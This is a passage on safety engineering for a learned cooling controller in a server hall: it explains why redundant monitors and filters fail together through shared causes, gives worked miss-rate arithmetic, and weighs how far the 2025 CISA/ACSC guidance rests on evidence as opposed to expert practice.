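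### Why the layers cannot simply be multiplied

If the safety filter and the runtime monitor each miss 1 in 100 hazards and their misses are independent, only 1 in 10,000 hazards will get past both. But the two may read the same sensor, and a fault in that sensor can make both miss the same hazard. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

A simple way to include it is to assume that a share $\beta$ of each check's misses comes from causes that affect both. If each check misses a hazard with probability $p$, the probability that both miss it is approximately

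$$P \approx \beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,p\bigr]^2$$

With $p$ = 0.01 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The two checks therefore miss about 1 hazard in 925 together, roughly ten times as many as if their failures were independent. Shared causes account for almost all of these misses.

A third check with the same weakness would reduce the combined miss rate only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. Keeping two checks but cutting the shared portion of each check's misses from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it to about 1 in 5,000. An operator who can afford only one improvement should therefore usually buy a separate sensor rather than another monitor that uses the existing one.

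The server hall has several possible shared causes:

- **One faulty sensor.** If the temperature sensor reads 1 °C low, the backup takes over when the air is really at 26.8 °C or slightly above. The air can then reach 27.7 °C while the display shows 26.7 °C, so an alarm set at 27 °C stays silent.
- **One wrong model.** If engineers use the same model to train the policy, run the filter and search for failures, an error in the chiller's starting time affects all three.
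- **One power supply or network.** A single fault can stop the learned controller, the monitor and the alarm to the operator.
- **One mistaken belief.** Two teams can write separate software and still make the same error because both relied on an outdated drawing of the pipes.

Checks can also fail together without any shared fault, because some hazards are harder for all of them. Suppose 90% of hazards are easy and each of two checks misses 0.1% of those, while 10% are hard and each check misses 9.1% of those. Each check then misses 1% of hazards overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both checks miss about 1 hazard in 1,200, nearly always a hard one. In the hall, a heatwave could be both hard for the filter's model and unfamiliar to the monitor.

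An experiment with ordinary software supports this. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported tests of 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Engineers can seldom measure $\beta$ for their own plant, because that would take many failures. The safety case should therefore list what the layers share, and engineers should test those things directly. For example, they could add an artificial error of 1 °C to the main sensor's signal and check which layers detect it. If none do, three layers give little more protection against that fault than one.

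### What the guidance is based on

The 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC cites no experiments on whether its measures prevent accidents. It refers mainly to other official guidance, definitions and background material. The agencies thank BP, several technology and cybersecurity companies, and Australian infrastructure operators for their contributions. These contributors know the equipment well, although some sell products that an operator might buy to follow the advice. The advice is best read as a summary of engineering practice. Expert judgement also shapes the more technical standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US aviation regulator, explain the second revision of ASTM F3269 in terms of design philosophy and good practice.

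There are good reasons to rely on such practice. No operator would run a hundred cooling plants without a backup to measure how often they overheat. By the rule of three, even a long trial without accidents provides little evidence about rare ones. Some of the advice needs no trial because it follows from arithmetic or logic. A backup that takes 20 minutes to respond can't protect a hall that overheats in 10, and a failsafe that nobody has tested may be broken. Precautions such as testing away from the plant also cost little compared with replacing a hall full of damaged servers.

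Engineering practice is a weaker guide where learned controllers differ from the machines it was developed for. A yearly inspection can be enough for a conventional controller, which stays the same until somebody edits it, but a controller that retrains every night may have changed by the next morning. A precaution can also stop working when a system grows, as Waymo's requests for human confirmation did. The advice to keep a human in the loop is the hardest to apply as written, because people can be slow to take over.

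Better records would let operators replace some of this judgement with evidence. Consumer Reports argues that crash counts can't support an informed evaluation unless companies also report how far their cars have driven. Industrial plants would likewise need to record hours of learned control, because ten switches to the backup in 100 hours would be alarming, but ten in 10,000 hours might be routine. The 2025 guidance advises operators to log the AI system's decisions, but it doesn't advise them to publish such figures or report them to a common body.
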